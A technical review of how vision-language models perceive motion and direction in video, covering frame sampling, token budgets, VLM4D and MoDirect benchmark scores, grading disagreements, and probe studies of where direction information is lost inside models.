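# Motion and spatial change in video: what vision-language models can follow, and how first-person and third-person viewpoints affect them

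## What does it take to follow motion in a video, and how do these models receive one?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Given a clip of a street, it can usually name what is there, such as a red car, a cyclist and a wet road. Questions about motion require different information, such as which way a car went, whether a wheel turned clockwise, how many cyclists rode off to the left, or which of two identical cups ended up nearest the door.

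No single frame contains the answer to any of these questions. A still can hint at one, since cars mostly travel nose first, but movement is a difference between frames. To report it, a viewer has to find the same object at two or more moments, compare its position and orientation, allow for any camera movement, and then choose a word such as "left" that fits the viewpoint the question uses. A model can go wrong at any of these steps, and a wrong answer alone does not show which. Researchers often call the whole ability spatiotemporal or 4D understanding, where 4D means three dimensions of space plus time.

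### Kinds of movement

*VLM4D* (Zhou, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) is a set of questions about moving objects in short videos, sorted by the kind of movement. Translation is movement from one place to another, as when a dog crosses a lawn. Rotation is turning about an axis, like a ladle going clockwise in a pot. Spatiotemporal counting is counting how many objects make a given movement. One good frame is enough to count the ducks on a pond, but counting only those that swim left requires comparing frames for every duck, without counting one twice when it leaves the picture and comes back.

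Real movement often mixes the categories. A toy truck driving laps around a track both travels and turns, and "clockwise" can describe either its path or its own rotation. The word also depends on the viewer's position, since a ceiling fan that appears to turn clockwise from below appears to turn counterclockwise from above.

### Reference frames

Every direction word needs a reference frame, meaning the viewpoint from which someone states the direction. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a car drives forward and turns left from its driver's viewpoint, while a camera outside the car turns to follow it. From the camera's position, the car heads right and into the distance. In the picture, however, the car hardly moves, because the panning camera keeps it near the centre while the background slides past. Someone with a map could also describe the car's motion relative to the fixed scene,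 as "towards the junction".

People who watched this clip said the car moved right, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said it moved left. Zhou and colleagues count that as an error, which is right if the question is about the camera's view, but "left" is correct in a different frame of reference. The model may have followed the car well and used the wrong frame, or it may have guessed without following the motion at all. Wording that specifies the frame, as in their note on a camel "turning left from its perspective", removes some of this doubt.

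*Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by testing only image-plane direction, which is whether something moves left, right, up or down across the picture. With one object and a still background, the camera's frame and the picture's frame agree. The task then tests only whether the model can tell left from right, but the videos look very little like ordinary video.

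### First-person and third-person footage

Egocentric (first-person) video comes from a camera worn by the person acting, often on the head. Exocentric (third-person) video comes from a camera that records the scene from outside.

A picture records where things are relative to the camera, so a worn camera adds its wearer's movement to everything in view. When the wearer looks left, the whole kitchen shifts right in the picture, including a cup nobody has touched. If someone carries the cup to the right while the wearer's head turns right, the cup may stay in the middle of the picture. In their survey of the field, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) add that hands and handled objects fill much of the footage from worn cameras and that things often disappear behind one another.

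The camera can move in third-person footage too. The car clip, for example, is difficult because the camera pans. The two kinds of video also tend to differ in content. Zhou and colleagues took their first-person clips from Ego4D, a collection filmed with head-mounted cameras, and most of their third-person clips from two other collections, which range from sport to everyday scenes. A difference in score between the two groups could therefore come from the viewpoint or from the content.

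### From video to tokens

A vision-language model normally receives a video as a limited number of still frames. Software picks these frames and drops the rest, a step called frame sampling. Molmo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, takes two frames per second, up to a cap of 128 frames for most of its video training and 384 for a final stage (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, *Molmo2*, 2026). When a video is too long for the cap, the sampled frames are spaced evenly over its length. The sample always includes the last frame, because most video players leave it on the screen when playback ends and a user may well ask about it.

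Next, the vision encoder cuts each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features, which describe what the patch shows in the context of the rest of the frame. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-Video divides each frame of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid, according to the model files inspected in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026). This gives 576 patches per frame, each 14 pixels wide.

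A projector (some teams call it a connector or merger) then turns the features into tokens, the units that a language model reads. A short word is typically one token. Many projectors also combine neighboring features, which leaves fewer tokens. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, combines each block of 2 by 2 features into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), while Molmo2 combines 3 by 3 for video. On a frame of 576 patches, the first method would leave 144 tokens and the second 64. Each of those 64 tokens covers 42 by 42 pixels, so an object that shifts by less than that may stay within one token, and the shift is then recorded only in the numbers that make up that token, if at all.

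Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens along with the question and generates an answer. Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 both place written timestamps among the visual tokens, so the text "3.0 seconds" comes before the visual tokens for that moment. Wu and colleagues write the steps before the language model as z = P(E(x)), where the encoder E processes the frames x and the connector P converts the result into the sequence z.

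If the encoder and projector both process each frame separately, only the language model can compare frames. It receives a separate representation of each frame and has to infer that the yellow object on the left at one second and the yellow object on the right at two seconds are the same ball moving right.

Some models do combine frames earlier, though in a way that helps less than one might expect. Of the 16 open models that Zhao and colleagues classified, eight encode each frame alone. The other eight, Qwen3-VL among them, merge every two frames into a single grid of tokens. For frames a and b, the first layer computes

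U(a, b) = ½ W₊ ∗ (a + b) + ½ W₋ ∗ (a − b)

The layer has one set of weights for each frame. W₊ is the sum of the two sets, W₋ is their difference, and ∗ means sliding the weights across the picture. Swapping the frames leaves the W₊ term unchanged and flips the sign of the W₋ term, so only the W₋ term depends on which frame came first. W₋ is only 3.5% of the size of W₊ in Qwen3-VL-8B and less than 10% in all eight models. Zhao and colleagues compare the result to a double exposure on film, where a moving ball shows up twice with little trace of the order. Later layers could in principle amplify that trace, but it is easier to find the direction of motion by comparing one grid with the next.

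Zhao and colleagues also swapped the frames within each pair, which changed the accuracy of Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V by at most 0.6 points. They used general questions about long videos, with frames more than two seconds apart, so the result doesn't show how swapping would affect questions about direction in short clips.

### A budget for eight seconds

Take an eight-second clip filmed at 30 frames per second, 240 frames in all. By default, Google's Gemini models take one frame per second and spend 66 tokens on each at low resolution or 258 at high resolution. The clip becomes eight frames, and 528 or 2,064 visual tokens. The other 232 frames never reach the model. Developers can raise the rate, and the cost grows in proportion:

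| Frames per second | Frames kept | Gap between frames | Tokens, low resolution | Tokens, high resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 s | 528 | 2,064 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.5 s | 1,056 | 4,128 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.2 s | 2,640 | 10,320 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.06 s | 8,448 | 33,024 |

Even the bottom row's token count is manageable for an eight-second clip. The low default makes more sense for long recordings, because an hour of video at one frame per second and high resolution uses about 929,000 tokens, nearly all of a one-million-token context window (the most the model can take in at once).

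The gaps between frames can hide motion. A ball that crosses the picture in 0.4 seconds lands in one of the eight frames or in none, and an object that moves right and returns between two frames seems to have stayed put. The gaps can also make rotation appear to go the wrong way, an effect called aliasing. A wheel that makes three quarters of a turn clockwise between frames looks the same as one that makes a quarter turn counterclockwise. *EchoPrune* (2026) applies a standard signal-processing rule to video models: the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. By that rule, a wheel turning once a second needs at least two frames per second, in practice a little more, and more still if its spokes all look alike.

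Google's documentation warns that fast action may lose detail at the default rate. *Improving LLM Video Understanding with 16 Frames Per Second* (2025) likewise argues that one frame per second may be enough for the overall theme of a video but loses quick changes. FPS-Bench, a test described in *FastBench* (2026), measures the frame rate each question needs by having human annotators find the lowest rate at which they can still verify the answer.

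Sampling more frames per second helps only up to a point. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test built around brief events, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then slipped to about 36% at eight and sixteen. Two reviewers also checked whether the frames taken at eight per second contained enough evidence to answer 300 samples. They judged that at least 278 did for each open-weight model. The models still answered only 21% to 32% of those samples correctly, so missing frames cannot fully explain their errors.

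Extra frames can even hurt performance. In *LazySloth (2026)*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.0% on clips of a few seconds from the RoomReader collection when given one frame per second, but only 11.5% when given every frame. The newer Gemma 4 E4B scored about the same in both conditions. The clips show people in conversation and do not test direction of movement, so these results are weaker evidence here than the hand-checked samples.

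A fixed frame rate is no longer the only option. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode, launched in September 2026, in which the model chooses which moments to load and can look again at a higher frame rate. Fixed sampling remains the default, and many published scores are based on it. For example, Zhou and colleagues left video models at their default settings, typically one frame per second, on clips that mostly run for three to eight seconds, so a model sampling at that rate answered from a handful of frames.

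### Reading a score

Most tests of motion use multiple-choice questions, so the first number to look for is the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. With four options, it is 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers. Real models rarely guess purely at random, but the calculation helps account for lucky guesses in the raw score.

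As a human baseline, Zhou and colleagues had people answer 100 randomly chosen questions from their set. The people got 98.8% right, which shows that the questions have clear answers and that the clips contain them. The comparison with models is not equal, though, because the people presumably watched the clips play normally, while a model may have received only one frame in thirty.

A model can score above chance without recognizing the motion. In a test with equal numbers of clips showing movement left, right, up and down, chance is 25%. A model that detects only whether movement is horizontal or vertical, and always answers "right" for horizontal and "up" for vertical, scores 50% without telling left from right. If 40% of the clips in a test show movement to the left, a model that always answers "left" scores 40%. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the above-chance scores in their own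 simple test to broadly similar biases.

A shortcut is any way to get the right answer without following the motion. If every ball that rolls right starts at the left edge, a model can answer from the first frame alone. If the question asks which way a waterfall moves, it can answer without the video. Lee and colleagues randomise the start and end positions and shuffle the answer options to block the more obvious shortcuts. Wu and colleagues recommend checking for shortcuts by running the same questions with no video, with a single frame, or with the frames in shuffled order. A model that does nearly as well under those conditions was not relying on the motion.

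Scores measure only a model's answers, so researchers study its internal features with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier trained to read one fact, such as "moving left", from those features while the model itself stays unchanged. If the probe works on videos it wasn't trained on, the features contain that fact in an easily readable form. Lee and colleagues point out that the model still may not use the fact when it answers.

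## How well do models answer questions about moving objects?

VLM4D, the question set that supplied several of the examples above, is the broadest test so far, and later teams still use it to evaluate new models. In mid-2025 the best model got 62% of the questions right, compared with almost 99% for people. A newer model has since closed part of that gap. The size of the remaining gap depends considerably on who runs the test and how.

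### What is in VLM4D

The set has 1,000 short videos and 1,816 questions. Real footage accounts for 600 of the videos and 1,371 of the questions, and the other videos are AI-generated. Zhou and colleagues cut each real clip down to the few seconds around the relevant action, so a model's failure can't be explained by the difficulty of finding the right moment in a long video.

People wrote the questions and correct answers for the real clips because the team found existing models too unreliable to draft them. GPT-4o supplied only the wrong options. Several people then checked the clips and questions in three rounds, dropping ambiguous clips and rewriting vague questions. One resulting question is whether a black and green toy truck is going clockwise or counterclockwise around a course, and the other options are "not moving" and "moving straight and not turning".

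The 400 synthetic videos come from Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. The team specified where the object should be at each step so that it would travel in a chosen direction, and discarded videos in which it didn't. GPT-4o wrote the questions for these videos, all about which way an object is moving. The answer options are "left", "right", "not moving" and a statement that no such object is there.

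That fourth option is the right answer in about a tenth of the synthetic questions and a similar share of the questions on real clips. These questions, which the team calls false positives, are about an object or event that never appears, and they test whether models accept a false premise. The remaining questions are mostly about translation, rotation and counting.

### The scores of mid-2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 23 models. The table gives a selection, in percent correct.

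| | Real clips | Synthetic, direction | Synthetic, absent object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 95.8 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.7 | 53.3 | 75.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 86.7 | 51.3 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 52.7 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
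| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.3 | 43.5 | 64.4 | 43.8 |
| InternVideo2-8B | 38.1 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 38.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 27.9 | 24.3 | 22.2 | 27.0 |
| Random choice | 23.6 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 24.1 |

After the correction for lucky guesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.0% corresponds to knowing the answer to about half the questions. Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral, barely beat random choice. (The viewpoint of the real clips made little difference to the leader, whose first-person and third-person scores are less than two points apart.)

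Newer and larger models generally did better. InternVideo gained more than 12 points from one version to the next, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL beat the 7-billion one by nine points. But larger models did not always score higher. VideoLLaMA3, with two billion parameters, scored 43.7%, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with 34 billion, scored 30.1%.

Llama 4 Scout, which Zhou and colleagues list as an image model, scored higher than every open model built for video, probably because it received more frames. According to the supplement, they gave image models as many frames as would fit in their context windows but ran most video models at their low default frame rates. On a five-second clip, one model could receive dozens of frames and another only five. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which design follows motion better.

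Accuracy also depends on the type of motion question. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (He, 2025), a thesis by a member of the VLM4D team, reports that the top models did best on translation, then rotation, then counting. Counting is probably hardest because a single count depends on several judgments of motion. If a model judges each object's direction correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges all four objects in a scene correctly only 41% of the time. Errors can cancel out and leave a correct total, but not reliably.

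### A coin flip on the synthetic clips

The synthetic questions follow one pattern with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but that is too low a baseline for judging whether a model can tell direction. A model that can see that an object is present and moving, but not which way it is going, can rule out "not moving" and the absent-object option, then guess between left and right. If the object moves in nearly all the direction clips, as the way the team made them suggests, this model would score about 50% on direction. It would also get all the absent-object questions right, which would bring its synthetic average to about 55%.

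Only two of the 23 models beat that figure: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 57.3% and Llama 4 Scout with 55.5%. The others weren't necessarily guessing, because a model that recognizes some directions can still score this low if it wrongly answers "not moving" to other questions. Still, the scores provide very little evidence that models of that generation could tell left from right in these videos, where people got 96% of the questions right.

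The absent-object scores also need to be read with care, because they rest on about 45 questions and each one is worth more than two percentage points. InternVideo2-8B got all of them wrong, so it never chose the option that the object was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 got 39 right, the most of any model, but scored only 44.0% on direction. A model that tends to answer that an object is missing will gain on absent-object questions and lose on direction questions. A high absent-object score may therefore reflect that tendency as much as accurate recognition of what is in the video.

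### How solid is the human baseline?

The human score is based on 100 questions, only about one in eighteen of the full set. He's thesis describes the participants as 51 English speakers with no background in computer vision, recruited through the research platform Prolific, so specialist training doesn't explain the difference between people and models on this test.

A sample of 100 questions is enough for the main conclusion. The human average could be off by a few points, but not by the 37 that separated people from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 5% of the questions in the full set were too muddled to answer, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and the human score would normally have been lower. Results for individual categories are less reliable. A sample in proportion to the full set would contain about 25 synthetic questions, with only two or three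 about absent objects, so the perfect human score in that column means little.

### Does it help to reason first?

Zhou and colleagues tested the models both by asking for an answer straight away and by asking them to write out intermediate steps first, a method called chain of thought. The scores in the table come from the chain-of-thought runs.

Reasoning brought no large advantage across the models, though it seemed to help in particular cases. On questions about 50 clips from DAVIS, one of the third-person collections, InternVideo2-8B scored 36.0% with reasoning, which is still weak, and 24.3% without it, which is no better than chance. Chain of thought often helps considerably with mathematics and logic, so its modest effect here suggests that the models go wrong before they start reasoning. If a model has misread where an object was in each frame, it can't recover the motion by reasoning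 about it.

The two main faults the team found in the written reasoning were irrelevant material and conclusions that did not follow from the steps. In the toy truck example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four leading commercial models whose answer matched its own description. Claude Sonnet 4 put the truck at six o'clock on the course, then three, twelve and nine, which is counterclockwise, but answered "clockwise". Grok-2-Vision also answered "clockwise" after describing a counterclockwise path down the left side, right along the bottom and up the right side. GPT-4o described the truck moving clockwise, from the right side to the bottom and on to the bottom left, but answered "counterclockwise".

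These examples, all from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, suggest that the written steps often don't produce the answer. Each of the four models gave the same answer with the steps as it did when asked to respond immediately. Some weaker models did change their answers. InternVL2.5-38B switched from counterclockwise to clockwise after reasoning that the truck had moved from left to right between two images. But a truck going either way around a loop moves from left to right for half of each lap, so that observation doesn't show which way it was going.

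### Marking the reasoning

Answers like these are hard to mark. If the truck went counterclockwise, Claude Sonnet 4 described the motion correctly but chose the wrong letter.

Zhou and colleagues had two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, grade the whole chain of reasoning in each response, and people settled any disagreements between the two. They chose this method because models that reason at length often mention every option, in varying formats, so a simple script that searches for an answer letter can pick up the wrong one.

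This is a defensible way to test whether a model understood the video, but it is a weaker guide to what a user would get, since someone who asks which way a truck is going will act on the final answer. The scores are also harder to reproduce, because another team would need the same graders, grading instructions and human decisions in disputed cases. Later teams have used simpler methods. *4DP-QA* (Cho, Badki and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of the answer with the correct option. *Trace4D* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that scores only the letter in the final answer and counts a response without a valid letter as wrong.

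### One model, several scores

Several models now have VLM4D scores from more than one source, and they often disagree.

| | Zhou and colleagues | He | Cho and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0 | 70.2 | 62.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 56.2 | – | 55.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.0 | 41.3 | – | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.8 | 43.3 | 52.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.3 | 37.7 | 45.1 | – |
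| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 51.4 | 59.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, scored seven points higher in the last column than in the first, although the model itself had not improved. InternVL2.5-8B scored ten points higher. Possible causes include the marking and the number of frames. Jang and colleagues give their own model 32 frames per clip, or more than six per second for a five-second clip, while the original test let video models run at about one per second. The instruction to reason first may also have hurt small models that reason badly. Since several of these changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

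Small models got their lowest scores from the graders that read their full reasoning, although those graders might have been expected to be more lenient about the format errors these models often make. The larger commercial models' scores varied much less. GPT-4o's scores stayed within two points across three sources, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same under the simple text comparison as under the two AI graders.

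The exception is the 70.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in He's thesis, which reports another version of the VLM4D results. The thesis describes the clips as five to fifteen seconds long and uses the March 2025 release of the model, while the conference paper uses the June release. The change in the model, the questions or the marking could each explain the eight-point difference. The difference affects how the models compare, since Gemini leads GPT-4o by 14 points in the thesis and by less than five in the paper.

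Sources can disagree about whether a newer model is better. Jang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scores eight points higher than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Cho and colleagues report that it scores one point lower.

So it is unsafe to compare models using scores from different papers. Small leads within a single paper are also suspect. With 1,816 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. Jang and colleagues, for example, report 61.29% for the eight-billion-parameter version of their own model and 61.12% for a rival, MLLM-4D. That gap is about three questions, too few to show that either model is better at following motion.

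### Newer models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has the highest published score of any general-purpose model. Jang and colleagues report 71.75% overall, with 74.69% on real clips and 62.70% on synthetic ones. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 55.62% in the same table. The 16-point gain is about twice the typical disagreement between sources, so it very probably reflects real progress. GPT-5 still trails the human baseline by 27 points.

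GPT-5 is almost 19 points ahead of GPT-4o on the real clips but only eight ahead on the synthetic ones, where its score is not far above the 55% that a model could reach by spotting the object and guessing its direction. Perhaps real footage offers more clues to a model with broad knowledge, such as which way a car is facing or where a road leads. The published scores can't confirm this, but a model that had only become better at telling left from right should have improved as much on the synthetic clips.

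Small models trained specifically on motion and geometry show the opposite pattern. The four-billion-parameter version of Trace4D scores 77.30% on synthetic clips and 60.10% on real ones. Its overall score of 64.32% is well below GPT-5's only because three quarters of the questions are about real clips. If synthetic and real clips counted equally, both models would score 68.7%. The score on real clips is therefore a better measure of whether a model can follow everyday video than the overall score.

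As of early December 2026, there appears to be no VLM4D score for any general-purpose model released in the second half of the year. Jang and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 to write explanations for their training data, but the only OpenAI models they tested were GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o, so newer models may have closed some of the remaining 27-point gap.

A high score on VLM4D may not carry over to similar but more exact questions. Jang and colleagues also built their own test of 1,200 four-option questions about how distances, directions and speeds change during a clip. GPT-5 scored 46.67% on it. It did best, at 68%, on questions about how the direction from the camera to an object changed, and scored only 32% to 37% on questions about speed, not much better than guessing.

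Some of that weakness may come from errors in the answer key. Software estimated the objects' positions in three dimensions, and fixed rules turned the estimates into answers. For example, an object counts as speeding up only if it covers over 20% more distance in each interval than in the one before. A person watching the clip might disagree with some of the answers, and without a human score there is no way to tell how often. Cho and colleagues had people check their own test over several rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8% on it, where chance is 40.8% because many questions have only two options. Corrected for guessing, that score falls to about 44%. The same correction gives about 50% for the VLM4D score that the same team reported for the model, so the result on the better-checked test roughly agrees with the VLM4D result.

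## Can models tell which way an object moved?

Everyday clips mix motion with camera movement, clutter and clues from the scene, so a wrong answer on VLM4D can have many causes. Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of these causes in their test of image-plane direction. Its simplest clips show one coloured shape sliding in a straight line across a plain background. Many models name the shape's colour correctly but do little better than chance on its direction.

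### One shape, four directions

The test set, MoDirect-SynBench, has four versions, one for each combination of object and background. The moving object is either a drawn shape, such as a circle, or a cut-out photograph of an object. The background is either plain or a photograph of a place. Each version has 6,000 clips, split equally among the four directions, and every model gets eight frames per clip. The table shows selected scores, in percent correct.

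| | Shape, plain background | Cut-out, photo background | Average of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 56.4 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.6 | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 30.2 | 34.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.6 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
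| MotionLLM-7B | 24.6 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Nine of the 17 models, about half, score near chance, averaging below 32%. Three of the nine, including MotionLLM, come from teams that set out to build models for motion. Lee and colleagues call the failure "directional motion blindness", though they say that most models, rather than about half, score near chance.

The team attributes most of the above-chance scores to biased guessing, but this explains the middling scores in the table better than the top ones. A model that could only tell horizontal from vertical movement would score at most 50%. Four models beat that on plain shapes, so they must tell at least some opposite directions apart. Even a score of 69.5% doesn't prove that a model can tell left from right, because a model that was always correct on vertical movement and guessed between left and right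 on horizontal movement would score 75%.

### Too few examples, or the wrong prompt?

One possible explanation is that training data contains few questions about direction of movement. Lee and colleagues searched LLaVA-Video-178K, a collection of 5.7 million question-answer pairs for training video models, for direction words, then had GPT-4o pick out the questions that really depend on the direction of movement. GPT-4o picked 0.91% of the collection, but that figure is too high. When people checked a sample from a similar collection, they agreed with only 19% of GPT-4o's picks. If the same error rate holds here, the true share is nearer 0.2%, or about 11,000 questions.

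Better prompts helped only a little. The team labelled the edges of the picture, added grid coordinates, and told LLaVA-Video-7B to note where the object started and ended before answering. The best combination reached 34.7% on plain shapes.

### Following the direction through one model

To find where the direction gets lost, Lee and colleagues trained linear probes at successive stages of LLaVA-Video-7B. The last stage is the answer position, the final token before the model's reply, whose numbers the model converts into the next token it writes. On plain shapes, the results were:

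| Where the probe reads | Directions read correctly |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Output of the projector | 96.5% |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Answer position | 95.3% |
| The model's own answers, for comparison | 27.6% |

A probe can recover the direction of motion at every stage of the model, including the one right before the answer, but the model still answers incorrectly nearly three times in four. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch the direction binding gap. In their account, the model encodes the direction but fails to connect it to the right answer option.

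Suppose a yellow circle moves right, and the options are A. Up, B. Right, C. Left, D. Down. The correct letter is B. In the next clip another circle moves right, but the options are now A. Left, B. Down, C. Up, D. Right, so the correct letter is D. Because the order changes from clip to clip, the model can't rely on one letter for "right". It has to register the direction, find the matching word among the options, and give that word's letter. A model that registers every direction correctly but always answers B when the object moves right will be correct on about a quarter of those clips.

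The team also used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to its intermediate layers, to see which letter LLaVA-Video would have chosen at each layer. Accuracy stayed near chance throughout, so the model doesn't reach the correct letter early and then lose it.

The model also did poorly without lettered options. When the team had it state the direction in its own words, only 19.7% of its answers were correct. The problem therefore also affects the step from the internal signal to a word such as "right", so the team's other name for the missing step, "answer-option binding", is too narrow.

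Lee and colleagues found the same kind of gap in nine models, but its size must vary. LLaVA-Video-7B's own answers are about 68 points less accurate than the probe at the answer position. Qwen3-VL-4B answers 66.6% of the same questions correctly, so its gap can be at most 33.4 points, about half as large.

### What can a probe work out for itself?

LLaVA-Video's vision encoder, SigLIP, processes each frame separately, so its output cannot represent movement between frames. The probe still scores 99.8% at this stage because it receives the features of all eight frames in order and can compare them itself.

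Write vₜ for the features of frame t, and suppose that a weighted sum of them gives the object's horizontal position, xₜ = a·vₜ + b. Then the displacement from the first frame to the last is

x₈ − x₁ = a·(v₈ − v₁)

This is also a weighted sum of features, which is what a linear probe computes. A positive result means "right" and a negative one means "left".

The team's own checks fit this explanation. For plain shapes, a linear formula recovered the object's position in each frame, accounting for about 99% of the variation. A probe given only the last frame's features minus the first's scored 99.8%, while one given the average of all frames, which contains no order, scored 30.1%. So the encoder records where the object is in each frame, and the experimenters supply the order. A later stage could work out the direction from these positions, but the encoder does not record the direction itself,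 although Lee and colleagues write that it "preserves direction".

(A probe on the middle frame alone got 41.6%. The team counts this as near chance, but it suggests that position still gives away something about direction despite the randomised paths.)

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It tested whether probes could tell a clip playing forward from the same clip playing backward. Probes on three encoders that work mainly frame by frame scored between 49.5% and 50.7%, where chance is 50%. Probes on three of four encoders designed to combine information across frames scored between 81% and 89%.

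The difference lies largely in the probes. Lee and colleagues gave their probe the order of the frames, so it could hardly fail. As Han and colleagues describe it, their probe pools the patches from all frames without marking their order. If an encoder processes each frame separately, a clip and its reverse give this probe the same patches, so it cannot tell them apart. DINOv2, an encoder for still images, scored exactly 50.0%, as expected. The 81% to 89% result is more informative, because there the features themselves must carry the order of events.

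Han and colleagues also found that a projector can destroy this information. They connected one of the successful encoders, an early version of InternVideo2, to a language model through a Q-Former, a projector that condenses a whole video into a fixed number of summary tokens. The combined model stayed near chance even after training on the task. With a simpler projector that kept the frames separate, it reached 95.1%. LLaVA-Video's projector also keeps frames separate, which is consistent with the 96.5% that Lee and colleagues measured after that projector. Their diagnosis may not apply to models with a Q-Former, because a Q-Former can lose the order of events before its output reaches the language model.

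The simplest form of the objection doesn't apply to the probe at the answer position. That probe reads one list of numbers rather than eight, so it can't subtract one frame from another. Any information about movement in that list must have come through the language model, which gathered it from the visual tokens.

The list could still hold "started on the left" and "ended on the right" as two separate facts, leaving the probe to combine them. Some of the team's measurements suggest this. They averaged the lists for each direction and then sorted clips by which average each one most resembled, a cruder method that requires no trained classifier. On plain shapes, this got only 45% to 53% right in the later layers, where trained probes got about 98%. If the model represented left and right as opposites, their two averages would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. At layer 21,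 the cosine was −0.35 on plain shapes and −0.03 on cut-outs over photographs. Up and down were much closer to opposite, at −0.72 and −0.81.

At the answer position, LLaVA-Video contains enough information to determine the direction. It is less clear whether it has computed the direction in a form that its remaining layers can use, especially for left and right. Some of the "binding" gap may therefore be a failure to finish computing the direction. A direct test would be to alter the supposed direction signal in the untuned model and check whether its answers change to match.

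### What training on plain shapes achieved

Brief training closes the gap. Lee and colleagues built MoDirect-Inst, a set of 100,000 training examples with simple shapes. About half ask for a direction, and the rest cover matters such as location, rotation and colour. The team kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model (LoRA). After about seven hours of training, LLaVA-Video-7B's score on new clips of the same kind rose from 27.6% to 99.7%.

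This is strong evidence that the encoder's features contain enough information for the task, however the probe results are interpreted. It also shows that the failure isn't a fixed limit of the design. But the skill carried over only partly to more realistic scenes, where accuracy fell as low as 61.0%.

To explain the drop, the team measured the direction signal at the answer position. For each direction, they took the average list of numbers over clips with that movement and subtracted the average over all clips, which gives an arrow in the model's internal space. After tuning, the arrow for each of the four directions had nearly the same orientation in all four versions of the test, with cosines above 0.9 in some late layers, but its length varied a good deal. The table shows the average length at layer 21 and the accuracy in percent. Its last two columns are for DeltaDirect, the team's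 improved training method.

| | Accuracy after tuning | Length of signal | Accuracy with DeltaDirect | Length with DeltaDirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, plain background | 99.7 | 28.9 | 99.6 | 28.3 |
| Cut-out, plain background | 81.1 | 20.5 | 85.5 | 20.9 |
| Shape, photo background | 75.3 | 18.5 | 86.1 | 21.4 |
| Cut-out, photo background | 61.0 | 14.2 | 72.5 | 17.0 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the tuned model represents direction in the same way everywhere, but too weakly in complex scenes to produce the right answer. They call this the magnitude deficit.

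### Is the signal really too weak?

The lengths track accuracy closely, but this may only be an effect of averaging. Each length is that of an average over many clips, which gets shorter when the signals in those clips point in different directions. Suppose the signal is at full strength in every clip but points the wrong way in some of them. If a share p of the clips is right and the errors are split evenly among the other three directions, the average keeps a fraction p − (1 − p)/3 of its full length.

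With p taken from the accuracy after tuning, this formula predicts lengths for the three harder versions of 75%, 67% and 48% of the length on plain shapes. The measured lengths are 71%, 64% and 49%. The averages therefore can't distinguish wrong signals at full strength from correct signals that are too weak, because both would produce almost the same pattern.

The team also stretched the signal in each clip to the length typical of plain shapes, and accuracy on cut-outs over photographs rose by 15.5 points. But they stretched it along the arrow for the correct direction, which they took from the answer key. The result shows that the arrow influences the answer. It doesn't show that the model's own signal was too weak, because pushing a model towards the right answer will usually raise its score whether its signal was weak or wrong. A fairer test of weakness would strengthen all four directions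 equally, without using the answer key.

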